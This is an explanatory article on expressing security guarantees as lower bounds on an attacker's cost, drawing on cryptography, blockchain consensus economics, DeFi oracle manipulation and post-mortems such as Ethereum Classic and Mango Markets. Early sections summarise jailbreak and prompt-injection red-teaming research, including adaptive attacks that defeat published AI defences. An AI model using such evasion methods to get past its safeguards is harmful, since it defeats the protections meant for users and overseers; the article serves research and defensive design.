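# Expressing AI security guarantees as bounds on what an attacker must spend

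## What does it mean to state security as an attacker's cost?

A security guarantee can be a claim that nobody can break a system for less than a stated amount of money, computing, working time or capital put at risk, rather than a claim that nobody can break it at all. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 1940s, and designers of blockchain protocols do so routinely. Since about 2024, some researchers have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence.

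AI developers would like to give three guarantees that might be expressed as bounds on what an attacker must spend. The first is that nobody will steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. The second is that nobody will get past the model's safeguards (its training to refuse dangerous requests, the filters, the monitoring and the account controls). A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though researchers set the threshold differently. The third guarantee is that no outsider can turn an agent against its user, for instance by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. Agents are AI systems that act for a user by reading email,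 changing files or spending money. An agent's permissions determine what it is technically able to read, change, send or spend.

No careful developer would make an absolute security guarantee. A bound on what an attacker must spend is a weaker promise, but it may still be enough to act on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might use such a bound. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to attack the system and expose its weaknesses. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards and how many harmful requests they get fulfilled in that time. It then compares those hours with the time a novice would be willing to spend, where a novice is someone with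 little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Safeguards could pass this test even if a determined expert would get past them.

Much of the practical experience with such prices comes from decentralised finance (DeFi), where lending, trading and similar services run as programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a bank in charge. People who build these services often argue that a service is safe because an attack would cost more than it yields.

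### From the work characteristic to the work factor

In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon made the idea exact by defining a cipher's work characteristic, W(N), as the average effort, in man-hours for example, needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text, averaged over all messages and keys. Once there is enough text to determine a single solution, W(N) drops quickly as N grows and then levels off. A cipher offers good "practical secrecy" if W(N) stays high for all the text that one key will protect, so that the enemy either gives up or finishes too late for the information to matter.

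An estimate of an attacker's effort depends greatly on which attack it assumes. Simple substitution, the cipher used in newspaper puzzles, swaps each letter for another and so has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶. Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. People still solve these puzzles by hand, because they can check a guess about one letter without knowing the other twenty-five. If each test could split the remaining keys into two equally likely halves, about 88 tests would be enough to find the right key.

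Shannon described the designer's task as maximising the *minimum* work the enemy must do, whatever the method of attack. Many ciphers had withstood every method their designers knew and then fallen to a new one. Shannon suggested that the designer either describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover whatever the enemy might try, or build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. The second approach would give "a lower bound of sorts" on the work.

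*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) applied the same idea to computers under its name from physical security, the work factor. The principle is to compare the cost of getting around a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. The paper's example is a four-letter password, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second would try them all in less than half a second.

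Saltzer and Schroeder listed work factor among the principles that apply only imperfectly to computer systems. Nobody can calculate a work factor for many protections, because a systematic attack cannot defeat them. The attacker instead waits for a hardware fault or searches for a mistake in the implementation, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long that would take. This warning largely applies to AI too. A developer could encrypt its model's weights with a cipher that nobody can break and still lose them to an employee with a valid password, who would not need to break the cipher.

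Most analysts and developers had since come to accept the principle, Richard Smith found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), partly because the profession had gained enough experience with other kinds of weakness to estimate the effort needed to exploit them. But Smith notes that these estimates "often defy direct comparison". For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial-and-error searches, but an hour spent on one is hard to compare with an hour spent on the other.

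### Why cryptographers can put a number on it

Cryptography avoids most of this problem because the best known attack on a cipher is usually public and consists of steps that one can count. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an algorithm's security strength as a number tied to the operations needed to break it. Strength is measured in bits, and each added bit doubles the work, so breaking an algorithm with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient.

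Factoring records let researchers check the counting against experience. The RSA cryptosystem relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and for decades researchers have competed to factor a published list of challenge numbers. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored one of 260 digits, RSA-260. As Scientific American pointed out, anyone can confirm the result with a division. John D. Cook's *New RSA number factored* converts a key of that size, 862 binary digits, to a security level of about 74 bits. Keys in serious use are much longer, at least 2,048 binary digits. Nadia Heninger, who took part in a 2020 record at 829 binary digits, said in remarks carried by SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating the recommended key sizes.

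These numbers don't describe a whole system, and they can change. In a December 2025 draft of its key-management guidance, NIST notes that the weakest algorithm and key size generally determine the strength of the protection. For example, a 256-bit key wrapped with a 128-bit cipher can provide only 128 bits of security. NIST also notes that a new weakness or an unexpected jump in computing power can end an algorithm's useful life early.

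A count of the operations needed to carry out an attack leaves out the cost of inventing it, which can be low. According to *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the AI company Anthropic used a team of AI agents to find an attack on a candidate for a new digital-signature standard. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model usage, and the person running the experiment had no particularly relevant expertise in cryptography.

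### Upper and lower bounds

All of these figures relate to a quantity that nobody observes directly, which is the least that any attacker would have to give up to succeed. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, named it the "cost to break" and defined it as the lowest expected cost, for anyone, of discovering and exploiting a vulnerability. One can try to bound it from above or from below.

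One successful attack is enough to establish an upper bound. If somebody broke the system for $5,000, the minimum is $5,000 or less. A lower bound is a claim that no attack within a stated class succeeds for less than a given amount, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. NIST requires designers of post-quantum ciphers, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, to meet a bound of this form. In the highest category, "any attack" that breaks the relevant definition of security must take computing resources at least comparable to those needed to find a 256-bit key by search. No one has proved such a bound for the ciphers that protect ordinary internet traffic. Cryptographers believe the bounds because many capable people have published their best attacks over many years, and because some of the ciphers rest, as Shannon proposed, on problems that no one has found a practical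 way to solve.

Failed attempts alone do not establish a lower bound. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the work factor to jailbreaks by measuring how much computing each of three automated methods needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests, with ten attempts allowed per request. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the most elaborate method reached only 36%, even though it had the most access because it works from the model's own weights. A collection of ready-made prompt templates reached half with about 21 trillion arithmetic operations per request, a trivial amount of computing. A tester who had run only the elaborate method would have wrongly concluded from its failure that the model held out against jailbreaks.

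The same error has occurred on a larger scale. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who designed attacks for each of 12 recent defences. The original testers had reported near-zero failure for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The original testers had measured the persistence of attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

Failed attacks support a lower bound only if there is reason to think they cover the class. Clymer and colleagues list what this requires for safeguards. The red team must be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, with comparable resources and good incentives. The test requests must represent what real users would ask, and the safeguards under test must be no stronger than the deployed ones. Any of these conditions could turn out to be false. Schechter proposed using a market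 instead. The developer pays a fixed reward for every distinct vulnerability, repairs each one, and waits until the reports stop. The lack of reports is then evidence that finding another flaw would cost at least the reward, since anyone able to find one for less is passing up a profit. This evidence is weaker if the people able to find flaws never hear of the offer or want the flaws for themselves.

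### What the attacker pays, and how often

Attackers spend different kinds of resources, which are hard to convert into a common unit. Computation is the easiest to convert. Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations because the count does not depend on the chip, and one can later convert it into electricity, hardware hours or dollars. Money is a natural unit for anything an attacker can buy, such as a ready-made exploit. Working time is harder to convert, because an hour of a specialist's work is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's, and some specialists are not for hire at any wage. Capital at risk, the usual unit in blockchain security, is money that the attacker must put up and may get back. An attack that requires a $10 million deposit could cost the attacker the whole deposit or almost nothing, depending on whether the protocol manages to confiscate it.

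The first break can take far more work than later ones, so it also matters which of these a figure describes. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) measured this difference for a common method by which two computers agree on a secret key. For an outdated, short key size, a one-off computation for each standard setting took a week, after which they could break each connection using that setting in a median of 70 seconds. Because many servers shared the same few settings, two such computations were enough for 92% of the vulnerable servers. By the time of the 2019 reprint, better hardware and software had cut the week to about two days. For a longer key size that was still in wide use, they judged the one-off computation to be within a state's means, and estimated that doing it once would expose traffic to 18% of popular secure websites.

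A worked example on the blog Chosen Plaintext (2015) shows how a defender can misjudge the risk when an attacker's costs are shared across targets. Suppose one target holds $10 million and another $100,000, and that breaking into either alone costs $1 million, while breaking into both costs $1.01 million. An attacker who is already going after the larger target pays only $10,000 more to include the smaller one, and makes a $90,000 profit on it. The owner of the smaller target misses this if they feel safe because attacking it alone costs $1 million. The average cost of $505,000 per target is misleading too, since it is still about five times what the smaller target holds.

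Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, assume that thieves can normally exploit one vulnerability in packaged software against many organisations. This applies even more to a hosted AI model, since all its customers may be using the same one. An attacker who has paid for a universal jailbreak can use it on many questions, or post it for others, until the developer blocks it. An attacker needs to steal a model's weights only once, because copying the file costs almost nothing and the developer cannot take it back.

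Saying that an attack "costs at least X" is a claim about the system and a class of attackers. Saying that it "costs more than it yields" adds a claim about what attackers want, which can suddenly become false if the prize grows, even though the system hasn't changed. Schechter reasons that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary who is after money, but a footnote adds that this fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Chosen Plaintext adds that attackers misjudge the prize. A thief who believes that a company stores a million credit card numbers may spend a hundred times what the 10,000 actually there would justify, and will still use the 10,000. The blog advises avoiding the comparison where possible by choosing keys so long that nobody has the resources for even the first break, so that the value of the data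 and the cost of repeating the break don't matter. Cryptographers can often do this because a longer key has little downside beyond some loss of speed.

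## How do blockchains and DeFi protocols calculate the cost of an attack?

Blockchain designers rarely have an equivalent of a longer key. Anyone may join the network that maintains a public blockchain, so anyone with enough money can acquire enough of the network to control it. The designers have to argue that this would not pay. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on the design of such protocols, writes the condition as an inequality:

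cost of corruption > profit from corruption

The cost of corruption is the least any adversary must give up to make the protocol misbehave, including bribes to participants and penalties the protocol imposes. The profit from corruption is the most any adversary could gain, including rewards from the protocol, money taken from applications that run on the blockchain, and winnings from bets in outside markets on the resulting turmoil. Nobody knows either amount exactly, so the designer compares a lower bound on the cost with an upper bound on the profit. The upper bound can be as hard to establish as the lower one, since nobody can list every bet someone might place on a protocol's failure.

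### Budish's three equations

In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) applies the inequality to a blockchain like Bitcoin. Participants called miners compete to add the next block of transactions by running a brute-force computation. About every ten minutes, one of them succeeds and collects a reward of new coins and transaction fees. If two versions of the ledger exist, honest miners accept the one with the most computing work behind it. Someone with more computing power than all the honest miners together can therefore replace the recent record. In a double-spending attack, the attacker pays for something, receives it, and then substitutes a record in which the payment never happened.

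Budish's first equation describes honest mining. Let N be the amount of computing power that miners supply, c the cost of running one unit of it for the time it takes to produce a block, and p the reward for a block. Anyone can start or stop mining. If the reward exceeded the miners' total costs, more of them would join, and if it fell short, some would leave. In equilibrium the two are equal:

(1) N × c = p

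The second equation is the condition that deters an attack. An attacker from outside the network brings A times as much computing power as the honest miners, where A is greater than 1, and runs it for t blocks' worth of time. If V is the value of a successful attack, the attack does not pay as long as:

(2) A × t × N × c > V

Since N × c appears in both, Budish substitutes one into the other:

(3) p > V / (A × t)

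The network must pay the reward p for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. The payment for ten minutes of honest mining therefore has to be large relative to everything an attacker could gain.

Budish assumes that sellers wait an hour before handing over what they sold and that the attacker spreads the fraudulent payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power, or 59% of the combined total, and lasts 14 blocks on average. A × t is about 20, so the reward for each block must be at least 5% of V. An attacker with a bare majority, as in the often-cited "51% attack", takes much longer to overtake the honest record. At 51%, the average attack would last 57 blocks and cost about 59 block rewards instead of 20, so pricing only that attack would overstate the minimum cost about threefold.

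Five percent of V per block adds up to 720% of V per day and about 263,000% per year. Protecting against a $1 billion attack would cost $2.6 trillion a year, or $25,000 per transaction, and protecting against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the world's entire 2023 GDP. Longer waiting periods reduce the cost. If the fraudulent payments and the waiting period together took a week, the required payment per block would fall to 0.09% of V, but protecting against a $1 billion attack would still cost $48 billion a year.

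Budish emphasises that security spending must rise in proportion to the prize, so if the prize grows a thousandfold, security must cost a thousand times more. Encryption is different because breaking a modern cipher takes vastly more work than using one. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, made the same complaint about mining in a 2016 essay that Budish quotes, writing that "cost of attack and cost of defense are at a 1:1 ratio".

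### Attacks that pay for themselves

Equation (2) gives the attacker's spending on computing, but the attacker also earns the usual block rewards once the substitute record becomes the official one. Budish proves that the net cost of an attack is zero under three ideal conditions: the attacker mines as cheaply as everyone else, the network does not adjust the difficulty of mining during the attack, and the price of the currency does not fall. The attacker then breaks even on mining, as honest miners do, and also keeps the proceeds of the fraud.

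Gans and Halaburda (2023) argue in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* that the net cost can even be negative. Their attacker is already a miner, so moving its computing power to a secret record weakens the honest network, and the attacker can win with less power than the whole network had before. Blocks on the secret record therefore take longer to mine, about 17 minutes instead of 10 if the attacker has 60% of the original power. More transactions arrive in that time than fit into a block, so the attacker can choose those with the highest fees. If the usual reward just covers the cost of mining, the extra fees make the attack profitable even if the attacker steals nothing.

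The result holds only if blocks are full, the currency keeps its price and new miners do not arrive too quickly. Users have no reason to offer fees if blocks are not full. The slowdown attracts new miners by raising fees on the public record too, and if equally efficient newcomers joined at once, the attack would have a positive cost again. A complete outsider also faces a positive cost, because an outsider needs more power than the original network, produces blocks faster than usual and has fewer high-fee transactions to put in each. But the outsider can stop after getting one block ahead, and in the basic model, where everyone mines at the same cost, the net loss is then at most the fees from one block.

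A miner starting with less than half the network's power can attack at a negative cost, provided its share is above a certain threshold. If the attacker can rent power from other miners, any miner could do it. Gans and Halaburda prove that the cost is negative but do not estimate its size, and Budish calls the net cost "slightly negative". Gans and Halaburda extend the result to some older protocols in which participants put up deposits instead of computing power, but not to voting-based protocols like the one Ethereum now uses. Gans and Halaburda (2024) narrowed the title to *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Proof of Work Blockchains* when the paper appeared in the journal Management Science.

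They conclude that the protocol's own incentives do not protect such a blockchain, and that something outside the protocol must be deterring attackers. One possible deterrent is the fear that an attack would crash the currency's price, although they call the evidence for this mixed.

### Losing the machines

So far the attacker has paid only to use the equipment, as if renting it for a few hours. Budish calls this a flow cost. An attacker who loses the equipment itself bears a much larger cost, which Budish calls a stock cost. The difference matters for Bitcoin because its miners use specialised chips that are useless for anything else. If an attack made these chips worthless, the attacker would lose the full price of the chips.

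Let C be the price of one unit of equipment. If an attacker must buy as much equipment as the honest miners own and then loses all of it, the deterrence condition becomes N × C > V. Budish assumes that equipment accounts for 40% of mining costs and that owners need a 50% annual return to cover risk and rapid depreciation. Under these assumptions, the reward per block needs to be only about 0.002% of V instead of 5%, or roughly 2,500 times smaller.

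The size of the attack that Bitcoin's payments to miners can deter depends heavily on whether the attacker would lose the mining equipment. Miners have earned about $250,000 per block in recent years. If the payment per block must be 5% of an attack's value, that is enough to deter an attack worth $5 million. If the attacker would lose the equipment, the same payments deter an attack worth up to $12.5 billion, which is Budish's estimate of the value of all the mining equipment. The larger figure might explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin in this way.

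The attacker's equipment might lose its value if the currency collapsed, but a collapse would also ruin honest holders and reward anyone who had bet on it. Such bets could be large: in April 2024, the outstanding Bitcoin futures contracts on the major crypto exchanges were worth about $24 billion. A court might punish the attacker instead. Budish grants that this would work, but a system meant to be independent of courts would then rely on them. The remaining possibility is that the protocol itself confiscates the attacker's capital.

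### Slashing

A protocol can confiscate an attacker's capital if the capital is on the blockchain. In a proof-of-stake protocol, participants called validators lock up deposits of the currency, and their influence is proportional to their deposits. Ethereum, which switched from mining to proof of stake in September 2022, makes a block final only after validators holding at least two thirds of all deposits have signed it. If two conflicting blocks both become final, holders of at least one third of the deposits must have signed both, and their signatures prove it. The protocol can then destroy those deposits, which is known as slashing.

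*Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) gives a simple lower bound on the cost of corruption for protocols in which validators who sign conflicting blocks lose their entire deposits. An attack costs at least one third of the total deposits, so the protocol is secure if the estimated profit is less than that. The calculation is harder with restaking, where validators pledge deposits that already secure one protocol to additional services, because a group of validators might attack several services and lose each deposit only once. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) therefore defines security for the whole network of validators and services, and proves that such a network is secure exactly when no profitable attack on it exists.

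The one-third bound assumes that the protocol can confiscate the deposits. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, examine when it can. They call an attack cheap if the attacker suffers no economic consequences, and "expensive due to collapse" if honest participants suffer along with the attacker. A protocol is "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" (EAAC) if every attack that creates conflicting records harms the attacker but not honest participants. They prove three theorems about when a protocol can be EAAC.

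| Messages between participants | Honest participants | Attacker's share of resources | Can a protocol be EAAC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive within a known time | May go offline | One half or more | No |
| May face delays of unknown length | Always online | One third or more | No |
| Arrive within a known time | Always online | Less than two thirds | Yes, using proof of stake with slashing |

An attacker large enough to succeed is also large enough to escape targeted punishment. In the first setting, protocols such as Bitcoin's prevent conflicting records when the attacker holds less than half the resources, so there is nothing to punish. The same is true of some proof-of-stake protocols in the second setting when the attacker holds less than a third.

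In the proof for the first setting, two groups have equal resources, and one is malicious and pretends that it never heard from the other. Since honest participants may go offline, the protocol must let each group carry on alone, so each builds its own record. When the malicious group publishes its record, a newcomer cannot tell which group was honest. Any rule that punished the attackers would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed. This theorem covers Bitcoin and every other typical protocol that follows the longest record, including those based on deposits.

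In the second setting, a malicious third of the network can communicate with two honest thirds whose messages to each other are delayed. It tells each honest group that the other is silent, so the two groups unknowingly confirm conflicting transactions. By the time they find out, the attackers may have sold their holdings. Even indiscriminate punishment then fails, because the attackers have no holdings left to lose.

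The positive result depends on keeping deposits locked for longer than it takes to discover an attack. The protocol allows for two communication times: the normal one, perhaps seconds, and the time participants would need to reach each other in an emergency, perhaps days or weeks. An attacker with less than two thirds of the deposits must use at least one third to sign conflicting blocks. That leaves the attacker with less than one third that is not implicated, so honest validators hold a majority of the remaining deposits and can carry out the confiscation. An attacker with two thirds or more could block the confiscation until they had withdrawn their deposits. Budish and colleagues cite earlier work by Tas and others that implies no protocol of this kind can do better.

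Slashing thus supports a bound on what an attacker must lose, but only for attackers below a certain size and on a network that recovers within a known time. It also covers only misbehaviour that leaves proof. Validators with more than a third of the deposits could halt Ethereum by refusing to sign anything, and this wouldn't prove their guilt because they might have lost their connection. Ethereum therefore penalises validators only slowly for not signing. Budish calculates that halting the network for a day would cost 0.09% of the honest validators' deposits, and halting it for two weeks about 21%.

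### Price oracles

An attacker can also make money from a DeFi service without corrupting the underlying blockchain. A lending service, for example, accepts one asset as collateral for a loan of another, so it needs the price of the collateral. Programs on a blockchain cannot look up outside information by themselves, so the service gets this price from a price oracle. Some oracles combine reports from many outside sources, while others use the price on an exchange that runs on the same blockchain.

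*Oracles in Decentralized Finance* (Aspembitova and Bentley, 2022) describes a borrower who inflates the recorded price of their collateral, borrows more than the collateral is worth and never repays. Suppose the service lends up to 40% of the collateral's recorded value. The borrower loses the collateral, so the recorded price must rise by at least 150% for them to break even, excluding the cost of moving the price. That cost depends mainly on the depth of the market.

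On the most common type of blockchain exchange, users trade against a pool of two assets. The pool holds x units of one and y units of the other, often a currency pegged to the dollar, and a rule keeps x × y constant. The price of the first asset is y/x. Anyone who buys it leaves less of it in the pool and more of the currency, so its price rises. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, define the cost of manipulation as the smallest loss, valued at the true market price, that an attacker must accept to shift the oracle's price by a factor r in either direction. For a single pool without fees, it is:

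cost = y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

Doubling the price costs about 12% of y, and quadrupling it costs 50%. Moving the price by the same factor costs twice as much in a pool twice as deep.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) simulates a small pool with 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) and 200,000 USDC, a currency pegged to the dollar. Ether starts at $2,000. Selling 50 ether into the pool lowers the price by 56%, to $889. By the formula, the seller puts in ether worth $100,000 and receives about $67,000, losing about $33,000. The capital needed for an attack therefore differs from the attack's cost, and some published estimates report the capital while others report the cost.

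Leaving out fees makes the formula a conservative estimate for this kind of attack. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019), an early derivation for the exchange Uniswap, notes that a lower bound calculated without fees still holds when the exchange charges them. But the bound covers only attackers who move the price by trading. Software bugs and attacks on a pool's governance can also produce false prices, as Müller and colleagues mention.

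An oracle can draw on several pools. If traders instantly remove any price differences between them, the pools behave like a single one with their combined depth. If the pools are independent, the cost of an attack depends on how the oracle combines their prices. An oracle that takes the median, weighting each pool by its depth, forces the attacker to move pools that hold at least half the total depth. A weighted average is more expensive to shift slightly but can be much cheaper to shift a lot, because each further increase in one pool's price becomes cheaper once that price has tripled. The attacker can then move the average by concentrating on a single pool.

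### How long the attacker must hold the price

A service can also make manipulation harder by averaging the price over time. The usual method, the time-weighted average price (TWAP), weights each price by how long it lasted. *ACon²* (2022), a paper on combining price sources, explains that a long averaging window dilutes a brief distortion, while a longer distortion gives other traders time to profit by correcting it. In the simulated pool, the average stayed close to $2,000 when the current price fell to $889.

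Aspembitova and Bentley first calculate how far the average price must move for an attack to be profitable, then how far the current price must move to shift the average that much, and finally how much capital that takes given the pool's liquidity. Their example assumes a 40% lending limit, a 30-minute averaging window and one minute before other traders react. Under these assumptions, the cheapest profitable attack requires capital worth 9.3 times the pool's liquidity, including collateral worth about five times the liquidity. In their simulations, an attacker with enough capital can profit under almost any combination of collateral and target price. They judge the oracle safe if few people could raise that capital, even if those who could would profit from attacking.

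The minute without a reaction is also an assumption, and much depends on it. Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), in *TWAP Oracle Attacks*, dispute what researchers had usually assumed about oracles that use the ordinary arithmetic mean, which is that the cost of manipulating the average grows in proportion to the window's length. They found a cheaper attack confined to one block, and showed that an attacker working with someone who controls two blocks in a row can manipulate the price for orders of magnitude less than earlier estimates. Whoever controls the second block can keep other traders out until the attacker has reversed the original trade.

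Ethereum's switch to proof of stake made this easier to plan, because validators now learn several minutes ahead which blocks they will produce. Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister (2022), who work for Uniswap's developer, estimated the effect on Uniswap in *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake*. For one large pool, shifting a 30-minute average price by 20% would take about $710 billion if the false price lasted one block, but $978 million if it lasted two. The two-block attack requires a validator to produce three blocks in a row. A validator with 1% of the network could expect such a run about once every five months, and one with 10% could expect it 181 times a month.

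Adams and colleagues call these amounts costs, but they are mostly capital that the attacker would get back. If the attacker controls the blocks and reverses the trade before anyone else can act, they lose only the exchange's fee on each of the two trades. The pool charged 0.05%, so fees on $978 million would be about $1 million. The $978 million is still an obstacle to an attacker who has to raise it, but it is about a thousand times what they would lose. The estimates also depend heavily on a few traders' decisions. One more deposit of about $1.2 million, spread over a very wide range of prices, would add around $360 billion to the capital needed for the shorter attack.

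### Flash loans

An attacker sometimes needs no capital of their own, because they can take out a flash loan. This loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction. A transaction can contain many steps, and if the borrower cannot repay by the end, the blockchain cancels all of them, including the loan. The lender therefore does not need to check who the borrower is or what they own. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026), a study of credit risk in DeFi, credits Qin, Zhou and colleagues with documenting how such loans enable oracle manipulation.

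Flash loans undermine any security argument that relies on how much money an attacker would have to raise. They also reduce the attacker's risk. Someone who uses their own money to move a price can lose it if the plan fails, but a failed attempt with a flash loan is undone, and the attacker loses little more than the transaction fee.

The formula for the cost of manipulation may not apply. It values the attacker's position after the price has moved but before anyone corrects it, so it assumes that the attacker cannot trade back. *ACon²* notes that nobody else can trade partway through a transaction. An attacker who reverses the trade within the same transaction therefore recovers everything except fees. So a service that relies on a pool's current price may have much less protection than the pool's depth suggests.

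Averaging prices over time removes most of this advantage. A price that exists only during a transaction has no duration, so it adds nothing to a time-weighted average. To influence the average, the attacker must keep the false price in place until at least the next block, but a flash loan is due before then.

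## What do reports on real DeFi attacks show about those calculations?

Victims, data companies and regulators have published detailed reconstructions, called post-mortems, of many attacks on blockchains and DeFi services. Readers can use them to compare the calculated cost of an attack with what the attacker paid. Some attackers paid the costs in the models, by renting computing power or spending money to move a price. Others avoided most of the cost by borrowing the capital for a few seconds. In the largest thefts, the attackers stole keys or compromised a supplier, so they didn't have to pay the modelled costs.

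### Renting a majority of Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic is a small blockchain that relies on miners, as Bitcoin does. In the summer of 2020, attackers replaced its record of recent transactions three times in about a month.

The first attack began on July 31. According to *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack*, a trace by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, the attacker rented computing power for about 17.5 bitcoin, then worth $192,000, and secretly mined an alternative version of the transaction record for 12 hours. Meanwhile, the attacker deposited 807,260 coins, worth $5.6 million, at the exchange OKEx on the public version, and OKEx credited them. When the secret version replaced the public one, the deposits disappeared and the attacker had the coins back, along with anything bought with the OKEx balance.

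In Budish's model, such an attack is unprofitable if the computing power costs more than the attack yields. In this case, the attack yielded 29 times the cost of renting that computing power.

The attacker also earned about 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth roughly $90,000 at the price implied by Bitquery's figures. That was nearly half of what the attacker paid to rent computing power. The attacker had paid double the usual price, so at the usual price the rewards would have almost covered the rent. This fits Budish's argument that an attacker who mines at ordinary cost breaks even on the mining. However, the attacker had not yet sold or spent the rewards when Bitquery wrote its report.

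The attacker put far more money into the coins that were spent twice than into mining. Finance Magnates' *OKEx May Suspend Ethereum Classic Following 51% Attacks Losses* reports that OKEx's investigation found the attacker had opened five accounts in late June and passed the exchange's identity checks. A month later, the attacker deposited 68,230 Zcash coins and converted them into the Ethereum Classic coins used in the attack. The attack therefore needed about $5.6 million in capital, nearly all of it recoverable, while the attacker's net spending on mining was about $100,000. CoinDesk reported that OKEx bore the loss and reimbursed its customers in full.

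Bitquery (2020) found that the second attack took at least $1.68 million, including about $1 million from the exchange Bitfinex. The third, at the end of August, replaced more than 7,000 blocks, but the loss was still unclear when The Block published *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020). The article cites a theoretical cost of $4,860 an hour to rent a majority of the network's computing power. At that rate, 12 hours would cost about $58,000, less than a third of what the July attacker paid. The network's computing power may have differed between the two dates, but a theoretical cost based on the ordinary rental price would also be too low for an attacker who has to pay double to get enough power at once.

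These attacks were so cheap because the attackers rented their equipment. Unlike the attacker in Budish's larger estimate for Bitcoin, people who rent computing power have no mining chips of their own to lose. Bitcoin Gold, another small blockchain, had the same weakness. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that about $1,200 in rental fees was enough to double-spend $72,000 there, not counting the attacker's effort and expertise.

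### Moving the price at Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service on the blockchain Solana. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg borrowed almost everything it had to lend, using collateral whose price he had inflated. The most detailed account of the money involved is the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), which contains the allegations of the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator.

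According to the complaint, Eisenberg put $5 million into each of two anonymous accounts. He then traded between them, so that one held a $19 million bet that Mango's own token, MNGO, would rise and the other the opposite bet. He bought MNGO on the three exchanges whose prices Mango's oracle averaged. In less than half an hour, MNGO's price on Mango rose from about $0.04 to $0.54, and the winning bet was worth over $200 million on paper. He borrowed $114 million against it and stopped buying, and the price collapsed.

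Eisenberg spent little to move the price. On one exchange, he paid just over $75,000 for about a million tokens, and the price there rose more than tenfold. The *Complaint* (2023) filed by the SEC, the US securities regulator, puts the purchases on all exchanges at over 4.5 million tokens. Even at $0.91, the highest price on any of them, they would have cost about $4.1 million. Adding the two deposits gives a generous estimate of $14 million for the money he put in, about an eighth of what he took. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders and kept $47 million.

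Mango's developers could have worked out that such an attack would pay. They knew how much was available to lend, which limited the prize, and MNGO was thinly traded. The price feed worked properly throughout. Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs Oracle Exploits*, from the largest oracle provider, points out that an oracle can report prices correctly while somebody manipulates the markets themselves. Using the median of the three exchanges' prices instead of the average would hardly have helped, because Eisenberg moved all three. They reached $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91, so even the median was more than ten times the starting price.

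Eisenberg could not be sure of the cost beforehand either. In a private chat six days before the attack, he reportedly wrote that there was "a bit unknown about how much hidden liquidity steps in". A calculation based on the market's visible depth leaves out traders who step in only after the price moves, so it can underestimate what an attacker must spend, which is an acceptable error for a defender.

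The opposite error is more dangerous. *Exploits Targeting External Dependencies Have Cost DeFi Over $630 Million in 2026* (Albert, 2026) describes an attack on the lending service YieldBlox in February 2026. Liquidity had disappeared from the market for one of its collateral tokens, and a single trade then raised the oracle's price for that token from about $1.05 to $106. The attacker borrowed the lending pool's entire reserves, leaving $10.2 million in bad debt. An estimate of the attack's cost made while the market was liquid would no longer have applied.

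Mango had also offered a reward of 10% of the amount at risk, up to $1 million, to anyone who reported a flaw. Someone who found this weakness could therefore report it for $1 million or exploit it for as much as $114 million, though exploiting it carried legal risk.

The size of that legal risk is unsettled. In 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The following year, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the prosecutors failed to tie any essential part of the conduct to the court's district. They pointed to a contractor's staff in Manhattan who helped detect the manipulation, and to an investor in Poughkeepsie who tried to withdraw tokens while the price was false.

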